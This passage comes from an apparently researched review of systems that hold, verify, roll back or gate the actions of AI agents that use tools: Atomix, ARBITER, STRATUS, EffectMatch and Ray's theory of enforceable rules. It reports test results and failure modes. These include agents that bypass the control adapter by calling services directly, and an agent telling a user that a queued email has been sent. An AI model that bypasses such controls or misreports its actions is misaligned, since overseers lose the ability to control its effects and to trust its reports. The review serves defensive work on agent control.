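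If the booking commits, Atomix sends the email and treats the reservations as final. If it aborts, Atomix discards the email and cancels the reservations, starting with those that depend on others.

Atomix treats a call according to its effect class:

| Effect class | Example | During the task | If the task aborts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bufferable | Writing a local file | Atomix holds the write | Atomix discards it |
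| Reversible, possibly at a cost | Changing a database row, booking a refundable room | The call runs at once | Atomix compensates for it |
| Irreversible | Sending an email, transferring money | Atomix holds the call | Atomix discards it |

An optional fourth class covers calls that also run immediately but don't need an undo step written for them, such as payment requests with an idempotency key.

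### Lost replies and 500 unwanted emails

To test recovery, the researchers ran GPT-4.1 on retail tasks from τ-bench and made tool calls fail at random. A run counted as a clean success only if the agent finished the task and left no duplicates, leftovers or failed compensations. In a separate test with a real mail connection, they set up 500 cases in which the agent had asked to send an email before the task had to abort.

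| Method | Clean success, 10% fault rate | Clean success, 30% fault rate | Unwanted emails sent (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 73% | 57% | 0 |
| Restore a checkpoint and replay | 63% | 53% | 200 |
| Saga compensation | 37% | 7% | 400 |
| Reserve, then confirm or cancel | 40% | 3% | 0 |
| Lock, log and roll back | 33% | 3% | 0 |
| No transactions | 27% | 0% | 500 |

Each success rate comes from 30 runs, so Atomix and checkpoint replay differ by only one run at the 30% rate (17 successes against 16). The two were also statistically tied over 114 runs at the 10% rate. GPT-4.1 completed only six of ten tasks with Atomix when nothing failed, so 57% is probably close to the most any recovery method could achieve.

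The methods differ in the email column. Replaying from a checkpoint restores the agent's memory but also repeats calls that have already taken effect. Atomix sent none of the 500 unwanted emails, which puts its true rate of sending such emails below about 0.7%, and it sent all 500 that it should have sent. Two older methods matched these results, but they needed about 50 and 30 lines of code for each tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

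Atomix's advantage in recovery comes mostly from cases where the reply is lost after the effect has happened. When the researchers introduced only this fault, in 10% of calls, clean success was 63% with Atomix and 30% without transactions. With only duplicate deliveries, the agent did slightly better without transactions (73% against 67%). The gap also narrowed, to 67% against 60%, when faults came in bursts of three. Failures in real systems often come in bursts, for instance while a service is down, so the result of 57% against 0% probably overstates what a company would gain. The 30% fault rate is also meant as a stress test. The researchers wrote their own versions of the competing methods rather than testing finished products.

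Results with other models were similar. At the 30% rate, Atomix scored 57% with GPT-5 on web tasks and 37% with Claude Sonnet 4 on desktop tasks, and checkpoint replay came within about four points in both cases. All of these models are now old, and newer ones would probably complete more tasks under every method, but whether the runtime holds an email back depends little on the model's ability.

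Waiting for earlier work can prevent conflicts when agents share a resource. In another test, four agents worked on the same orders, some trying to cancel an order and others to change its address. They committed about five conflicting changes per run without transactions, and none in 100 runs with Atomix. Locking the whole workflow also prevented conflicts, but it made agents wait 45 milliseconds on average even when they worked on different orders.

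### Trying a change on Kubernetes without making it

A Kubernetes cluster has no general way to keep a change pending while somebody inspects the result. The closest feature is the server-side dry run, which skips the write and returns the object the API server would have stored, or an error if it would have rejected the request. An agent can use this to catch a misspelled field, a missing permission or a violation of a cluster rule before it changes the cluster.

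Controllers act only on what the cluster has stored, so a dry run can't show what they would do. A new Deployment can pass a dry run even if no machine has room for its Pods or the program crashes at startup. For the reporting database, a dry run of deleting the volume claim would succeed without showing that Kubernetes would later remove the disk.

Dry runs do not build on one another either. If an agent rehearses the scale-down and then rehearses deleting the claim, the database's Pod is still running during the second rehearsal because the first changed nothing. The agent would need a copy of the cluster to see the two steps together. A colleague may also change the cluster between the rehearsal and the real request.

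### Four small repairs

*ARBITER* restricts the model further, letting it propose only four kinds of repair and never giving it permission to change the cluster. The controller summarises the problem from measurements and recent changes. A planner, either a fixed set of rules or a language model, then returns one action with a target and a reason.

| Action | Limit per repair | Automatic undo |
|---|---|---|
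| Add copies of a program | One copy | Yes |
| Give a program more processor time | A tenth of a processor core | Yes |
| Evict Pods from a crowded machine | One Pod | No |
| Return to an earlier version of a program | No extra capacity | No |

A validator that doesn't use a model checks the proposal against these limits and a list of forbidden targets. Just before the change, the controller also checks quotas, disruption budgets and how many other repairs are in progress. For the first two actions, it saves the old setting and restores it if Pods stop being ready during an observation period. Readiness is a fairly crude test, since a shop can become very slow while all its Pods still count as ready.

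The researchers tested ARBITER on a four-machine cluster running a simulated social network. In ten runs they installed a faulty version of one program. Following fixed rules, ARBITER restored the earlier version every time, in about 80 seconds. Kubernetes' standard autoscaler either made five copies of the faulty program or, when the fault slowed the program without using the processor, did nothing. In the second case the social network handled 183 requests a second, compared with 398 with ARBITER.

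In another test, the front end was slow because of a fault in a service behind it. The fixed rules and a Claude Sonnet model both chose the right service in all five of their runs, and the autoscaler never did. The right repair didn't always make the application faster, though. When a neighbouring program slowed a machine down by using too many of its resources, ARBITER evicted a Pod as planned in all five runs, but the system handled fewer requests than with the autoscaler alone (561 a second compared with 620).

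The validator allowed 77 of 78 recorded model proposals and refused one that asked for three extra copies. It also refused all 11 inputs that the researchers wrote to break the rules, such as a command to delete a whole section of the cluster. The samples are small, but a short list of permitted actions is easy to enforce. ARBITER could not have deleted the reporting database's claim, because deletion isn't on the list. The short list also prevents it from repairing most cluster faults.

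### STRATUS and the rule against making things worse

STRATUS, which also appeared in the SREGym repair tests, has much more freedom to act and relies on undoing its mistakes. Kang and colleagues describe a system that divides a repair into limited transactions and saves a checkpoint for each. An "undo agent" records the actions on a stack and undoes the latest first, as a saga does. After each transaction, STRATUS measures the severity of the problem as a single number and keeps the changes only if the cluster is no worse than before, a rule called transactional non-regression.

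Suppose STRATUS changes a network port and raises a memory limit, and more requests start to fail. It restores the old memory limit, then the old port, and tries another repair. The bad repair causes a few minutes of extra failures, but its changes don't stay in the cluster.

In the SREGym tests, STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired the most faults when the cluster had no unrelated disturbances, but Claude Code did better when there were some. STRATUS may have undone good repairs because the disturbances made them look harmful, but with Kimi K2.5 the disturbances didn't reduce its success rate. SREGym scored whether the fault was gone, so the scores don't show how completely STRATUS restored the cluster after a failed attempt.

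The rule can also fail if its severity number leaves out some of the damage. A repair that restores the checkout but stops the nightly accounts could pass if the number reflects only customers' requests. And if one of the actions deleted a disk, the stack records the deletion but cannot restore the data.

*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of reliability research, counts this rule as a rollback mechanism and recommends that agents have one. It cites only one system, STRATUS, for that recommendation, which fits Ding and colleagues' finding that such mechanisms are rare.

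### Checking the result and not only the request

Atomix can settle a set of effects together, but it doesn't check whether they are the right ones. In one test it committed all 22 invalid changes, and it stopped them only when the researchers added their own check. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes EffectMatch, a system that makes such a check the main condition for committing.

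In one example, an application approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The agent sends a correct database command and the database reports success. But the database has a trigger, a rule that runs an extra action after certain changes, and it adds a notification that nobody approved. A gate that inspects the command can't detect the notification, because the command doesn't include it.

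EffectMatch needs a list of approved changes, *A*, before the run. The list has to come from the application or the person responsible for the task. If the agent wrote it, the system would only be comparing the agent's work with the agent's own intentions. EffectMatch then runs the command in a database transaction and keeps the transaction open. Recorders on the tables log every write, including those by triggers, and these writes form a second list, *E*. There are three possible verdicts:

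- **Exact.** *E* is complete and equals *A*, so the system commits.
- **Diverged.** *E* is complete but differs from *A*. In the example, the system rolls back both the payment status and the notification.
- **Indeterminate.** The system can't establish that *E* is complete, so it doesn't treat the result as a success.

The verdict goes into a permanent record, which later tasks must check before they build on the result. Without this record, if the program crashed, the next worker might find only the message that the command had succeeded.

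The researchers compared EffectMatch with direct execution and with more conventional safeguards. They introduced hidden extra writes, missing writes, duplicates and altered values:

| Tasks | Wrong results committed by direct execution | Wrong results committed with a conventional safeguard | Wrong results committed with EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 database tasks | 27 | 27 (rules about the command) | 0 |
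| 12 business tasks | 117 | 117 (undo after a tool error) | 0 |
| 206 business tasks | 492 | 276 (undo after a tool error) | 0 |

EffectMatch also kept every correct result. In the largest test, undoing after any tool error discarded 21 of 618 correct results, because the agent had already recovered from the error. EffectMatch allowed some duplicate writes, since writing the same value twice can leave the right result.

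The zeros are less surprising given that the system had the right answer to compare with, which for the 206 tasks was the saved result of an earlier correct run. It is harder to say who would write the list for a new task. If the task is to cancel an order, a program can work out the new status and the refund from the company's rules. But if the task is to "reduce the cost of our cluster", nobody knows beforehand which objects should change, and an agent is useful partly because it finds out.

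Tests with live agents measured only whether EffectMatch interferes with the agents' work. Three agent set-ups each did six tasks three times with it. They saved the right result in 51 of the 54 runs, and did so in the other three after the researchers fixed a fault in how their software finished a run. No agent produced a wrong result, so EffectMatch had none to catch.

Cordon's designers argue that a defence can't separate two cases if it has the same information about both, and another experiment illustrates this. Zhang and colleagues prepared 38 pairs of requests. In each pair, one request was harmless and the other would cause a hidden effect, but the information available beforehand was identical. GPT-5.6 Sol, reading only that information, approved both requests in eight pairs and held back both in the other 30, so it let through eight harmful requests and held up 30 harmless ones.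 Running each request and checking its result before accepting it gave the right answer for all 76.

Holding effects back until they are checked works best for databases, which can leave a change uncommitted. Many outside services can't. In a test with GitHub, EffectMatch read the issue back after each request and detected all 40 cases in which somebody had changed the title. It stopped the next step, but the changed title stayed on GitHub. Kubernetes would probably have the same problem, because controllers start acting on a change as soon as the cluster stores it.

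### A promise that no gate can enforce

Some rules cannot be enforced perfectly by any gate, however good its information about the present. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies gates that must allow, block or replace each action before it happens. A perfect gate never lets the agent break the rule and never interferes with an agent that would have kept it. Ray proves that such a gate can exist only if violations of the rule happen at a definite moment that the gate can recognise. Examples of such rules are "Send nothing after the user withdraws access" and "Never send more than $1,000 a day to one recipient", which a gate can enforce by adding up the payments and blocking the one that would exceed the limit.

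A gate can't enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it has to decide as soon as the agent asks to pay. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and the gate can't take the money back. If it refuses, it may block an agent that would have confirmed. The rule is also never definitely broken, since the confirmation could still come later.

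Software that can hold effects as well as judge them, such as Atomix and Cordon, can hold the payment until the agent also requests the confirmation, then release both. This works only if the confirmation doesn't depend on the payment. If a seller confirms only once the money has arrived, the software would wait forever. A company can also change the rule to "confirm within an hour", so that a missing confirmation counts as a failure at a definite time. But a gate still can't make the confirmation happen, so somebody has to arrange a refund if it doesn't.

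Ray's perfect gate also needs correct answers to the questions in its rule. "Never send personal data to an unapproved address", for example, depends on recognising personal data, and a model that judges this will make mistakes. With fixed information, there is a limit to how well the gate can trade off missed violations against wrongly blocked actions, and adding judges with the same information can't improve on that limit. Blocking also changes what an agent tries next, so Ray warns that recordings of agents without a gate may not predict how well the gate will work. Tests on running agents can show little benefit, as with the gates on τ²-bench that didn't significantly reduce premature commitments.

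### When the label is wrong

Every system that holds some effects and releases others depends on someone labelling them correctly. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately labelled the email in their test as reversible, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 unwanted emails. In a different test, with 200 trials for each kind of mistake, a wrong effect class let 17 irreversible effects through, and a missing undo step left 35 effects in place. When an adapter named too narrow a resource, agents made 66 conflicting changes. Naming too broad a resource caused only extra waiting, so the broader one is the safer choice when a developer is unsure.

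Undo steps can also fail. Atomix marks such cases as unresolved so that a person can deal with the remaining effects. In a test with deliberate failures in the undo steps, it labelled all 600 transactions correctly, including 43 that weren't clean. With the marking turned off, it reported 36 unresolved transactions as clean.

### Ways around the adapter

None of these systems controls a call that doesn't pass through it, such as the PocketOS agent's direct call to Railway. ARBITER reduces this risk by keeping the cluster's credentials away from the model, though it can't take away a credential the agent finds elsewhere.

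Before EffectMatch runs a command through its own database connection, it checks what the account can reach, including functions that contact other systems, and refuses to start if it finds a route that it can neither watch nor block. It checks again before it commits. In one test, the account gained an extra permission between the two checks, and EffectMatch refused all 20 commits. Checking raised the time for a small database operation from about 13 to 29 milliseconds. The checks cover one account on one kind of database, and each further service needs its own.

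### "Queued" is not "done"

When Atomix holds an agent's email, the agent receives the reply "queued". This is harmless for a confirmation at the end of a task, provided the agent doesn't tell the user that the email has been sent. It is an obstacle when the agent needs the outcome to continue. For example, an agent that emails three hotels to ask for their best price can't choose one until they answer, but Atomix doesn't send the emails until the task finishes.

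The developer who connects Atomix to an agent can choose to end the transaction after the three emails and start another when the answers arrive. But ending the transaction makes the emails final, so a problem that the agent discovers later can no longer stop them. Many useful tasks involve such exchanges with other people, and in those tasks holding effects back protects only the work between one message and the next.

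A transaction can also end half done. Suppose the agent has queued two irreversible effects, a bank transfer and an email that says "I have paid". Atomix has to release them one after the other. If the transfer goes through but the mail server rejects the email on every attempt, Atomix stops and records that only the transfer happened. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no runtime above the tools can prevent this, because the bank and the mail server would both have to support a shared commit. Releasing the transfer first can at least limit the damage, since a transfer without an email is usually better than an email about a payment that never happened.

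### Waiting

Holding effects back can make other users wait. EffectMatch locks the database tables it is watching until it commits or rolls back, so nobody else can change them. In Atomix, an agent that hangs can hold up every later transaction on the same resource until the coordinating software stops waiting for it. If that software tries to save time by advancing a frontier too early, Atomix no longer keeps transactions in order. In a test of this mistake, all 200 transactions committed in the wrong order. The current version of Atomix also runs as a single process, and its developers don't claim that it would work across several machines.

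Waiting for a person usually takes much longer. All of ARBITER's repairs required approval, but in the experiments a script approved every plan that passed the validator, so the 80-second repairs include no time for human review. If an engineer needs ten minutes to review the plan, the same repair takes more than eleven, and the cluster may have changed by then. ARBITER rechecks quotas and disruption budgets just before it acts, and a check such as CommitGate's could also catch an expired approval, but neither updates the diagnosis. ARBITER can also be set to skip approval when the planner reports high confidence, at least 0.95 in the version the researchers installed, but they left this option off. Where the planner is a language model, the model writes its own confidence score.
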